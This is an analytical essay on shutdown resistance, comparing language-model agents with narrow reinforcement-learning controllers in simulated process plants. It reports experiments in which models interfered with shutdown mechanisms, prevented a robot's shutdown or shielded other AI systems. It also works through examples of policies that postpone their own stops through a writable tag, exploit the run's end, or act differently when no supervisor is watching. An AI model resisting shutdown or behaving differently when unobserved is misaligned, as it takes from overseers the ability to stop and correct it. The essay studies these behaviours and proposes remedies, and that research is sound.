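Neither plant experiment gave a model notice of its own shutdown, but experiments outside process plants have. The largest, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a written message that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the list. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, some did so in up to 97% of trials.

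Thorstad reports that, with no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues found, to their surprise, that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

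A robot experiment comes closer to physical control. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room and received pictures from its camera. The room contained a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. These rates may not really differ, because with only ten trials the 95% confidence interval for the real robot runs from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made the behaviour less frequent in simulation but did not eliminate it.

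The model in this experiment still differs from the tank policy, even though it learned of the shutdown through a sensor. The camera image contained a written label and showed a hand on a red button, which a language model can interpret because many texts and images explain what it means. A narrow patrol policy with the same camera would receive the same pixels, but the press would have no more significance for it than a moving shadow unless its training had included presses that reduced its reward or engineers had taught it to recognise them.

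The third case resembles the manager's order most closely. As Thorstad describes it, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model then tried to get the shutdown cancelled. At that point the shutdown was only a decision that nobody had announced to the model, and nothing had happened to its equipment.

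A language model can also apply the idea of shutdown to other machines. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, summarises work at two Californian universities in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro acted to keep other AI systems from being shut down. At a plant with several learned controllers, if one were retired, a narrow policy running another would detect only a change in the process.

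In all these experiments the models could also act on the shutdown, because they worked in a computer environment, controlled a robot whose code they could reach, or could send messages. The two plant agents have far narrower outputs. The distillation supervisor chooses a pair of composition targets, which can make the product purer or less pure but can't cancel a manager's order. It also writes rationales, and OperAItor's model writes justifications. If operators read these and judge the agents by them, the text could affect how long they keep each agent in use. Neither study examined this possibility.

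### Wording and motive

Critics have mostly disputed the idea that these experiments show a drive to survive. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the models were unsure which of two instructions to follow. The company's interpretability team rebuilt the maths test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times for each wording. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was the request that would shut it down, so trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure.

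| What the user's message contained | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown might come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same statement, with the news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the two clearest versions, over 500 runs each. When the researchers delayed the shutdown until after the model had submitted its answers, so that it no longer conflicted with the task, all three models complied every time. In a one-week replication on BlueDot's blog, with 100 runs per condition, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of runs with the original wording and in none with Google DeepMind's.

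If a test finds no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%, and if it finds none in 100 runs, up to about 3%. A plant agent that decides every five minutes makes more than 100,000 decisions a year. Few of those would involve a shutdown notice, but a small remaining failure rate could matter if such notices were common. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and expects that resistance could return in a modified test.

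A commenter on the post argued that a model might work out that staying on helps with its task and still comply with a shutdown instruction because it gives explicit instructions more weight. The clearer wording would then outweigh the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every situation in which the same reasoning might lead to harm. Another participant replied that the aim of finishing the current task explains all the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict full compliance under the clear wording.

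For the comparison with narrow controllers, the numbers in the table matter more than the dispute about motive. The shutdown and the maths problems were the same in the first and third rows, and only the user's message changed, yet compliance rose from 7% to 100%. Information about shutdown clearly affected the models' decisions, and they needed no further training to use it. This finding weakens the case for a survival drive, but it supports the claim that a sentence can give a language model usable information about shutdown, which no reading gives a tank policy. Rosenthal's added instruction supports the same claim, since it changed the distillation supervisor's behaviour just as abruptly.

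### How far the evidence stretches

Thorstad gives four reasons for not drawing large conclusions about catastrophic risk from the maths test. The task could not cause serious harm, and the test was one study of one task. The resistance that persisted after models were instructed to comply came largely from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed resistance in other models. The last two reasons don't fully support each other, because Google DeepMind's experiment showed that clearer wording worked on three models but did not test it on Grok 4, which had resisted most persistently. The third reason also applies only to trials with an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted in most trials.

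The first reason does carry over to plants. A model working through a list of sums can stop without losing anything important, and no physical process depends on it. But an agent running a distillation column might have a good reason to delay its shutdown for ten minutes if nobody else were ready to take over. None of the experiments above included a case where stopping immediately would have been dangerous.

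*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Three raters scored whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on the last criterion. The review includes systems available up to mid-2025, so it does not cover the models of late 2026.

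Its rating for situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and of its own circumstances, is more relevant to perception. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "weakly implausible", with the strongest study pointing against situational awareness. Positive results could reflect memorised facts about AI systems rather than a model's recognition that those facts apply to itself. The rating would change to "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

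A model can understand the sentence "the controller will be replaced on Friday" without connecting the controller with itself. The maths test avoided this problem by addressing the message to the model. Lynch and colleagues' emails were harder, because the model had to infer that it was the system the supervisor meant. A shift log would probably be harder still, since it might refer to the agent by a tag number such as AIC-101, or by a vendor's product name that appears nowhere else in the prompt.

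Newer models reason about their own situation in at least some settings. OpenAI describes models that, late in training, produced elaborate reasoning about whether they were being tested and what the test rewarded. Some of this reasoning was so tangled that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training. A model that reasons about its training might also reason about how that training will change it or shape the model that replaces it.

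No plant-simulator reading could lead the tank policy to reason this way. Training can teach it to avoid takeovers, but it never has any information that it is being trained or that a successor will exist. A language model trained further on a plant simulator could, in principle, treat a simulated takeover as a clue to what its developers are trying to teach it and choose its response accordingly. The evidence so far comes from general-purpose training and tests, and it is not yet known whether a model would reason this way about valves and setpoints.

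### A difference of degree

The opposing view is that a language model and a tank policy are both functions from an input to an action, usually with fixed weights, and that the prompt is a large observation. Vyas and colleagues write the language model's proposal as a draw from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the prompt, and the tank policy is $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t)$. If $p_t$ contains only the current readings, the language model cannot compare today's valve position with yesterday's command, and neither can a tank policy without memory.

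The independence argument also applies to both. Let $S$ again be 1 if somebody will take the agent out of service within the next day and 0 otherwise, let $p_{1:t}$ be all the prompts so far, and let $W$ stand for everything the model absorbed in training. Whatever the model computes, $M_t$, depends on these and perhaps on some unrelated random numbers, so

$$I(S;\, M_t) \le I(S;\, p_{1:t},\, W).$$

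If the prompts contain only temperatures, and neither the temperatures nor the training text has anything to do with the manager's decision, the right-hand side is zero, even if the training text includes every book about industrial automation. General knowledge could give the model a base rate for how often managers replace controllers, but a narrow policy can adapt to a base rate too.

When the readings do contain some sign of a coming shutdown, prior knowledge helps the model interpret it but cannot make it stronger evidence. In the earlier constructed example, operators halve the tank's feed before most planned stops, and a feed cut raises the probability of a stop the next day from 2% to about 25%. A narrow policy would need many recorded stops to learn this, while a language model might guess, the first time it sees the feed halved, that maintenance could follow. But on that evidence,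 neither controller could justifiably be more than about 25% confident of a stop the next day.

The narrow policy could make better use of unlabelled numbers than the language model. Suppose both controllers receive the same row of figures every minute, without names or units, and the seventh figure is the loop's mode, with 0 for manual and 1 for automatic. A policy trained on thousands of simulated takeovers may have learned that its moves have no effect when the seventh figure is 0. The language model cannot identify what that figure stands for unless the prompt includes enough history for it to infer the pattern. Adding the heading "loop mode" to the column is enough to give the language model the advantage.

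An engineer can also give a narrow policy the same information as the log entry by adding a single input that changes from 0 to 1 when a replacement is due. With suitable training, the tank policy could learn to respond to that input. On this view, language-model agents and narrow policies differ in their inputs and training rather than in kind.

The reply is that an engineer has to foresee the replacement, add an input for it, and simulate enough replacements for the policy to learn what the input means. A language model can cope with log entries that nobody planned for, such as notes that the licence runs out on Friday, that the night shift will run the column by hand until the new vendor arrives, or that head office may change its mind. A narrow policy would need an input for each of these before training began. The language model's flexibility is a real difference, even if every message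 could, with enough work, be turned into a number.

A language model might also have more information about $S$ than the heated tank's policy even when its prompt contains only numbers. Providers update and retire language models, sometimes on dates that they publish. If a model's training text included such a date and its prompt included a timestamp, $W$ and $p_{1:t}$ together would carry information about $S$. The heated tank's policy could not infer this from a clock, because its training would include nothing about when anyone meant to retire it. The example is hypothetical, and it depends on the model recognising which version it is.

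None of the experiments described here tests whether a language model restricted to numbers can anticipate its own shutdown. Rosenthal's supervisor comes closest, since its inputs are mostly labelled figures, but the study measured how well the column kept to its specification, not what the model could detect about being overridden. Vyas and Mercangöz also measured the plant's behaviour, by counting stops. In the shutdown experiments, the researchers always supplied words, in a message, a set of emails or a label on a button, so the results cannot show how much a model would have detected without them. A fair test would have to give the language model and the narrow policy the same signals.

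## Which simulator signals make shutdown matter to a narrow controller's decisions

Whether a shutdown signal matters to a controller's decisions depends on the rewards before and after the stop and on what the controller can do about it. The same status value can therefore be useful in one simulator but not in another.

### A hard push before a stop

In a constructed example, the heated tank's policy can make a hard push, opening the steam valve fully for a few minutes to deliver more warm liquid. The push earns 1 extra point at once. Twenty minutes later it costs 2 points, because the overheated coil heats less well, but the simulator charges that cost only if the policy is still in control. There is a 5% chance of a stop in any twenty minutes, and the readings give no warning. Leaving out discounting, a push is worth on average

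$$1 - 0.95 \times 2 = -0.9,$$

so a well-trained policy never pushes. (This assumes a training method that counts the stop, since some algorithms ignore overrides.)

Now an engineer adds an always-accurate input that changes from 0 to 1 when a stop is due within twenty minutes. A push loses 1 point when the input is 0 but gains 1 point when it is 1, because the policy will no longer be in control when the penalty arrives. The best policy now pushes before every stop, although it cannot change when stops happen. The warning adds an average of 0.05 points per opportunity to push.

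A weaker warning can be worth nothing. If the available signals put the probability of a stop at $q$, a push is worth

$$1 - 2(1-q) = 2q - 1,$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above one half. A signal that raised the probability from 5% to 25% would contain real information about the stop and still leave the best action unchanged.

Finally, the engineer gives the policy a second output, a tag that it can write to. (A tag is a named value in the plant's control software.) A write marks the current batch as unfinished, and the scheduling program then postpones the stop by sixty minutes. Each write costs 0.5 points, and the policy earns 1 point for every minute in control. Delaying a stop therefore gains

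$$60 \times 1 - 0.5 = 59.5$$

points, far more than a push. The best policy writes to the tag and saves the push for the last twenty minutes before the postponed stop. If the tag works repeatedly, the best policy keeps writing and never stops.

Training could produce a policy that routinely delays its own shutdown without receiving any signal that a shutdown is coming. If a write at any moment postpones whatever stop is due in the next twenty minutes, a write made without the warning gains $0.05 \times 60 - 0.5 = 2.5$ points on average. The warning raises the average to about 3 by letting the policy skip unnecessary writes.

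### Value of information and control incentives

The warning and the tag correspond to two concepts that *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, one node represents the decision, and others represent utility, which here means reward. An arrow into the decision comes from something the agent observes before it decides.

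A variable has *value of information* if observing it before the decision would raise the agent's best expected utility. The graphical test adds an arrow from the variable to the decision, then checks whether the variable could still carry information about a reward the decision affects, once the decision and all other observations are known. If it could, the diagram allows value of information; otherwise, no choice of probabilities and rewards will make the variable worth observing.

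In the tank, the stop passes the test because it determines whether the policy is penalised for its push, and the policy cannot tell from the temperature whether a stop is coming. A manager's order can fail the test if the policy already receives the scheduled date and the order affects the reward only through that date, because reading the order then adds nothing. A change in the order would still change the date and so the policy's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, and they point out that designers may want one for a shutdown button, so that the system stops when asked.

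An *instrumental control incentive* concerns influence. There is one on a variable $X$ if the agent's choice would matter even if it could affect utility only through $X$. Everitt and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \ne \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

for every optimal policy. Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would follow if $X$ alone responded to the choice $d$. The graphical test is simple: the diagram must contain a path of arrows from the decision to $X$ and on to utility.

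No such path runs from the steam valve to a stop that occurs at random. The tag creates one, because writing to it delays the stop and the policy earns reward in the extra hour. The hot-running tank from earlier also has one, because the valve can affect whether operators take over, and a takeover loses reward. That policy read only the temperature. A control incentive requires an output that can influence the stop, but it doesn't require the policy to observe the stop.

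Both tests use only the shape of the diagram. A warning that raises the probability of a stop to 25% has the same diagram as one that raises it to 100%, although only the second changes the best action in the push example. The tests can therefore rule an incentive out, but a positive result means only that some choice of numbers would produce one. Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need to know which variables cause which. That need is less of a problem in a simulator, because engineers wrote the causes into it. The tests also apply only to a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

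The diagrams can also be used to find a remedy. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to manipulate users' opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer affects the reward. In the tank, the simulator could keep crediting the policy after a stop with whatever it would have earned in control, minus any points it would have lost later because of a push. A push would then lose 1 point whether or not a stop was coming, and a write to the tag would lose 0.5 points and gain nothing. Riedl and Harrison's simulation for interrupted robots has a similar effect.

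### Channels that a simulator can provide

The table applies this reasoning to seven channels, roughly in order of how much they add. The last column gives a prediction for a policy that experiences stops in training and loses reward because of them. Nobody appears to have tested the whole series on one simulated plant.

| Channel | What it reveals about a stop | What the policy could do with it | What training should produce |
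|---|---|---|---|
| Process variables only | Physical traces such as a feed cut; nothing about a decision made in an office | Allow for the average stop rate; stay out of conditions in which operators step in | The same caution every day |
| Valve readback | That a command is having no effect now | Use another valve; resume smoothly | Compensation during a takeover |
| Mode signal | That the loop is in manual now | The same, with less need for memory | The same, and different behaviour in each mode if the rewards differ |
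| Countdown to a stop | When the stop will come | Prepare the plant, or run up costs that fall due afterwards | Behaviour that changes as the stop approaches |
| Operator activity log, coded as numbers | What operators have been doing, and what preceded earlier takeovers | Anticipate takeovers; drop whatever prompts them | Extra caution when a takeover is likely |
| Writable tag that can delay the stop | Little by itself | Postpone the stop | A write whenever the extra reward exceeds its cost |
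| Free text | Dates, reasons and plans | Nothing, until training connects the coded text with outcomes | Usually no change |

The countdown is the first channel in the table that reliably provides information about the future. A readback and a mode signal indicate a takeover that has already begun, and they help mainly when the policy still controls another valve or has to resume control smoothly.

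The tag is an output as well as a signal, and its effect depends on what the engineers have connected to it. In many simulators, a "batch in progress" flag would not affect when the run ends. An engineer can check this quickly with the path test, by tracing everything each policy output changes in the code and looking for a route to the condition that stops the run.

Free text comes last because of how much it can contain, although a narrow controller would probably learn more from the countdown.

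### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

In one published experiment, a single status value determines whether an agent is penalized for an action. The task comes from the same gridworld collection as the off-switch test. Leike and colleagues gave the agent a short route and a long route to its goal, and the short route crosses a marked tile. A coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent's input shows the result. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when the supervisor is present, but none when the supervisor is absent. Leike and colleagues wanted it to take the long route in both cases.

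"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two agents, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to take the short route whenever the supervisor was absent. Each was a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained for a million steps on grids of numbers. The agents had no prior knowledge of supervisors, but they could learn this behavior because the value indicating the supervisor's presence predicted whether the short route would be penalized.

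Rainbow left the off switch alone but still acted differently when the supervisor was absent. The supervisor only changes the reward for one move and doesn't override any, so an algorithm that ignores overrides can still learn to act differently when a signal shows that nobody is watching.

A plant simulator could reproduce this by accident. If engineers penalised rough valve moves only while an "operator at console" flag was 1, because that is when operators complain about them, the tank policy would learn to move the valve gently when the flag was 1 and roughly when it was 0. Leike and colleagues compare their task with diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, although engineers had programmed the cars to do so and the gridworld agents learned their behaviour.

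The experiment made learning easy, though, because the supervisor was present in half of all episodes and the penalty was large. A planned stop might occur on one day in fifty, so a policy would need much longer training to learn a response to it unless the simulator made stops more frequent than at the plant.

Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies but do not test them. One is a training penalty that grows with the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence. The other is random inspection, which gives the agent a constant reason to act as if it were being watched. Inspection would work only if the policy's inputs did not reveal when one was under way.

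### Time limits

Many policies have trained with a countdown for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Simulated episodes usually end after a fixed number of steps, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) examines how this affects learning. If the task really ends at the limit, the remaining time is part of the state, and a policy without a clock cannot observe it.

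Their simplest example is much like the hard push. An agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for 0 points or jump to a second state for 1 point. It can't leave the second state, and it loses 1 point for every step it spends there. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, so that the run ends before the agent starts losing points. A policy with a clock can learn this plan, but the best choice for a policy without one is never to jump, provided the run lasts more than one step.

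The pattern also appears in a more complicated task, in which a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for travelling forwards. In runs of 300 steps, PPO with the remaining time as an input learned to leap forwards and fall just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". Standard PPO, without that input, did not learn the leap. A fall would ruin a longer run, but here the run ended before the fall could reduce the reward.

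In another task, an agent drives a car behind a slow queue and must reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the run. PPO with a clock adjusted how much risk it took to the remaining time and distance, while PPO without one settled on a fixed pattern based on its car's position. Neither version could affect the time limit.

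Engineers often use short episodes only to give the policy varied experience, and the task itself continues past the time limit. Training should then add the estimated value of the last state, as it can when a takeover cuts a run short. Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot this way on 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Ending the heated tank's episode after 24 hours is normally a training convenience, because the real tank keeps running after midnight. If the training code treats midnight as a true ending and the policy has a clock, the policy benefits from pushing the tank harder in the last twenty minutes of every simulated day, since the consequences fall after the episode ends. The policy would carry that habit into the real plant, where the consequences appear at 12:20 a.m.

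### Accidental clocks and scripted operators

A controller may still be able to infer the time after the clock is removed from its inputs. Pardo and colleagues note that other observations, such as the distance a robot has travelled, can correlate with time, and that past observations or a recurrent network may partly make up for a missing clock. If every episode has the same length, a count of elapsed steps gives the same information as a countdown.

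Slow changes in equipment can also serve as clocks. Suppose every simulated day starts with a clean steam coil, and scale builds up steadily until midnight. A policy that remembers its recent valve openings and temperatures can estimate the amount of scale, and from that the time. If the training code treats midnight as a true ending, the policy learns to push the coil when it is heavily scaled. At the plant, heavy scale means cleaning is overdue, so the policy would push the coil when it could least tolerate it, because of a deadline that existed only in the simulator.

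Resets can leave a similar pattern. If each run starts with the tank at exactly 20 °C, a recurrent policy can recognise the start and count from there. A policy that cannot tell the time may still learn something false from a time limit. Pardo and colleagues point out that the ending appears random to such a policy, with an apparent probability in each state that depends on how the policy behaves. If the tank is usually at 70 °C at midnight, when the run ends, training may wrongly link being at 70 °C with a higher risk of the run ending.

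Simulated operators are another source of such signals, because scripts are more regular than people. Suppose the script takes over exactly ten minutes after the temperature passes 78 °C. A policy with ten minutes of memory can run the tank at 79 °C for nine minutes, cool it briefly and start again. It is in effect timing the takeover from its memory of the temperature, although no engineer gave it a countdown as an input. Real operators would react after varying delays, and some would probably notice the pattern.

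Engineers can make these clues less reliable by varying episode lengths, starting conditions, operators' delays and the valve positions operators choose. They could then use a separate predictor, like the one suggested earlier for plant logs, to test whether the policy's inputs still reveal the time left in a run.

### The off-switch cart-pole

Artefacts can also mislead researchers who measure avoidance, as an early experiment showed. In 2016 Möhn trained Sarsa and Q-learning on two versions of cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a learner balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. One was the ordinary version, and the other was an off-switch version that interrupted the learner whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of centre. Möhn compared the time the cart spent on each side and concluded that interrupted learners stayed further left.

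The way steps were counted could explain some of that difference. In a later comment, rmoehn credits Stuart Armstrong with spotting the problem. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line and come back, and the count then resumed. An interrupted cart had no steps after its first crossing. A learner indifferent to interruption could therefore appear to avoid the right-hand side.

A second version of the analysis left out every step after a crossing and used about ten times as much data. Möhn then found the following average positions:

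| Algorithm | Never interrupted | Interrupted beyond 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

The interrupted carts still stayed slightly further left, but the shifts were small compared with the spread of positions (standard deviations between 0.37 and 0.49). Möhn withdrew the earlier conclusion and wrote of having "more questions than answers".

The off-switch version included an interruption signal in the learner's observation. It added little or no useful information, because the cart's position already determined whether the learner would be interrupted. Any avoidance would have come from the position alone. The learner also had no way to disable the interruption, and Möhn suggested adding one to later tests.

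### Learning the risk of a stop

Later work has made the stop harder to predict. In Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, a human observer ends the episode after too much behaviour that the observer dislikes. Operators in factories and at data-centre cooling systems are among their intended applications. Each step adds a hidden cost $c$, and the probability of termination at step $h$ is

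$$\rho\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t - b\right), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $b$ represents the observer's initial patience.

In a tank version, each minute of hot running might add 0.5 to the running total, with $b$ equal to 6. The chance of a takeover in the next minute is then about 0.25% at the start, 12% after eight hot minutes and 50% after twelve. The running total matters to the policy's decisions, but no instrument measures it. The temperature is 80 °C throughout, so a policy that reads only the current temperature can't tell the second hot minute from the twelfth.

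Tennenholtz and colleagues estimate the total from experience. They train three small networks to predict terminations from recent states and actions, add up the predicted costs, and feed the sum to the policy as an extra input. They also use this sum to set the discount, so future reward counts for less when termination is likely. In a driving game where the simulated passenger disliked coins, their method averaged 8.7 points. An ordinary policy-gradient method averaged 5.3, and the same ordinary method with a fixed penalty for each termination averaged 5.9. When a model of five people's decisions controlled the terminations, the scores were 8.3, 4.9 and 7.4, in the same order.

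A recurrent policy that received the same history, but not the estimate, averaged only 3.4 and 5.0. The history contained enough information to estimate the risk, but ordinary training made poor use of it. This suggests that a plant-control policy may not learn from a channel just because it is among the inputs. Supplying a computed takeover risk as a number could have a much larger effect than supplying the raw log. The experiments used games and five runs per method, so the size of the effect at a plant is unknown.

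*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) adapts the set-up to a fixed policy. A person decides when to take over for a set number of steps, and the aim is to help them judge where the policy performs well. This is closer to plants that freeze a controller's weights before service, where only the operator can learn from takeovers.

A stop signal can also give a policy too little information about what the operator wants. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft, with an emergency stop that triggered when the craft descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid the stop stayed away from the ground and never landed. When training also kept the new policy close to an earlier, imperfect one, it learned to land. Pronovost and colleagues explain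 that many behaviours avoid the stop equally well, so training needs some other basis for choosing among them. Similarly, if operators stepped in only when a tank was hot, a policy trained only to avoid takeovers could leave the steam shut and the tank cold.

### Ramp-down, exploitation and avoidance

A policy that changes its behaviour before a stop may be doing any of three things, and they call for different responses from engineers.

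An orderly ramp-down prepares the plant for a stop. Suppose that stopping with a hot tank reduces the score by 3 points and that cooling the tank beforehand reduces it by 1. With a reliable warning, cooling improves the score by a net 2 points. Without one, cooling at an arbitrary moment loses 1 point to avoid an average loss of 0.15, so the policy never does it. The warning makes good behaviour possible only if the simulator deducts the 3 points even though the policy is no longer in control.

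In end-of-run exploitation, a controller uses the same warning to act in ways whose harm comes after the stop, as in the hard push and the robot's leap. This doesn't postpone the stop, but it can damage equipment and leave problems for the next controller or the operators.

Avoidance delays a stop or makes it less likely. A controller can develop it without any warning of the stop, but it must have some influence over the stop, through a tag, an operator's reactions or the process itself.

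Two changes to the simulator, with retraining after each, would help to separate ramping down, pushing, and writing to the tag. If engineers subtract costs that arrive after the stop from the policy's reward, it no longer has a reason to push but still has a reason to ramp down. If they disconnect the tag but keep the warning, the policy has no reason to write to the tag, though it may still ramp down or push. Without retraining, it might keep writing to the disconnected tag because of its earlier training. Engineers should also measure when stops occur, because if the schedule doesn't depend on the process, only avoidance will change the timing.

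The categories can overlap. A policy might write to the tag because cooling will take ten more minutes, which delays the stop for a reason the operators would accept. One way to allow this without permitting an indefinite delay is to limit the tag to a single ten-minute extension.

Recent research has concentrated on shutdown avoidance. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who train gridworld agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The aim is to make an agent neutral about how long it runs, and neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each available length. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues consider the method promising for removing resistance to shutdown.

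In the tank example, neutrality would remove the incentive to write to the tag to gain an extra hour. But a policy that is perfectly neutral by the same measure, and could end its run on time or an hour late, would still finish late half the time. It would also have no reason to give up the hard push, because between two runs of equal length, the one that ends with a push earns 1 point more.

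## Whether a controller that adapts to shutdown also represents it

A tank policy has adapted to shutdown if it holds the tank at 70 °C because takeovers reduced its reward in training, cuts the inflow when its steam valve stops responding, or writes to a tag to postpone a stop. Engineers can observe all of this in the logs. Whether the policy represents the stop depends on how it computes valve commands from its readings, and quite different computations can produce the same commands.

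### Four things that could be inside the policy

In a hypothetical version of the heated tank, the policy controls both the steam valve and the inflow, and operators sometimes take over the steam valve.

The policy may have learned only a habit of caution. Running hot reduced reward in training, so the weights would produce cautious moves at every temperature. In that case, nothing inside the policy would differ between a day with a takeover and a day without one.

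The policy may *track a correlate* of the shutdown. For example, one number in its memory could rise whenever the valve readback differs from the last command, and the policy could cut the inflow when that number is high. A stuck valve or a faulty position sensor would raise the number in the same way.

It may *predict loss of control*. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines control in a way that suits this case. An agent in situation $s$ is in control of a variable if the variable's next value $S'_j$ depends on the agent's action $A$:

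$$S'_j \not\perp A \mid S = s.$$

While an operator holds the steam valve, the policy's steam command doesn't affect the next temperature, so the policy has lost control through that valve. A state that predicted this loss would rise before the operator took the valve, perhaps as the minutes of hot running added up.

Finally, the policy may have a *concept of its own operation ending*. The same internal state would then become active for a switch to manual, a scheduled stop and a replacement, because in each case the policy's later commands have no effect. That state would not become active when somebody retired the controller of a neighbouring tank.

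| Inside the policy | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Compare runs at the same temperature with and without signs of a takeover | The same moves in both |
| Tracked correlate | Make the readback faulty while the valve still obeys | The policy reacts as if it had lost the valve |
| Predicted loss of control | Precede takeovers with several different warning signs | One internal state rises after any of the signs, but not after a faulty readback |
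| Concept of its own operation ending | Find the state that precedes switches to manual, then check it before scheduled stops, replacements and a neighbour's retirement | The state responds to all the policy's own stops and not to the neighbour's |

The last test has a confound. If every shutdown also ends the policy's rewards, an internal state that only predicts low reward would pass. Such a state is likely to exist, because many training methods teach a network to predict future reward. Engineers would need to add a case in which the rewards stop but the policy still controls the valves, such as a feed failure.

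Most of the adaptation described so far requires only a habit. For instance, the agents that disabled the off switch in the gridworld needed just a rule linking positions to moves.

### Probes and interventions

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at the network's activations, the numbers that its units compute at each step. In a recurrent policy, some of these numbers make up the memory, $h$. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to read a fact from them:

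$$\hat{P}(\text{manual}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Researchers run the policy in a simulator and label every step with the loop's true mode. They then fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to some of the runs, without changing the policy, and test the formula on the others.

A probe's high accuracy can mean very little, because if the loop is in manual 1% of the time, a probe that always answers "automatic" is right 99% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, therefore measures how much of the gap between that baseline and 100% a probe closes, so 99.5% accuracy here would count as 0.5. If the policy receives a mode signal, a probe will probably find it in the activations whether or not training gave it any importance, so researchers also fit a probe to the raw inputs for comparison. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) adds a control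 probe trained on randomly shuffled labels; if the real probe's error is no lower than the control's, the real probe has found nothing.

Even a sound probe result does not show that the policy uses the information. Suppose the tank policy's memory holds two numbers, the temperature error $h_1$ and a running measure of valve mismatch $h_2$, and the policy sets the inflow to

$$f = 1 + 0.05\,h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2.$$

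A probe can read the mismatch perfectly, but the mismatch has no effect on the inflow. Such numbers can end up in memory as a by-product of storing recent readings and commands, and ordinary training doesn't tend to remove them if they do no harm.

Researchers test whether the policy uses what the probe detects by changing the activations and watching the actions. They can add the probe's direction to the memory, remove the information, or replace the memory with one from another run. In the tank, they might add the "manual" direction while the loop is in automatic. If the policy uses that information, it should adjust the inflow as it would in a real takeover. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that an edit must be selective, because damaging the network would also change its behaviour. It compares each edit with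 no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

Allchin's experiments show that decodable information can go unused. In each task, a simple hidden machine changes state as symbols arrive. The agent sees the symbols and chooses about half of them, but it can't see the state. It earns a point if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In one task, the sequence had to end in 1000. The probe read the state with accuracy 62 percentage points above the baseline, but the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate. In a similar task, Allchin edited the memory of five trained agents to indicate a different state. The edit produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the five agents, it produced that action no more often than random edits did.

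### Hidden facts inside a robot hand

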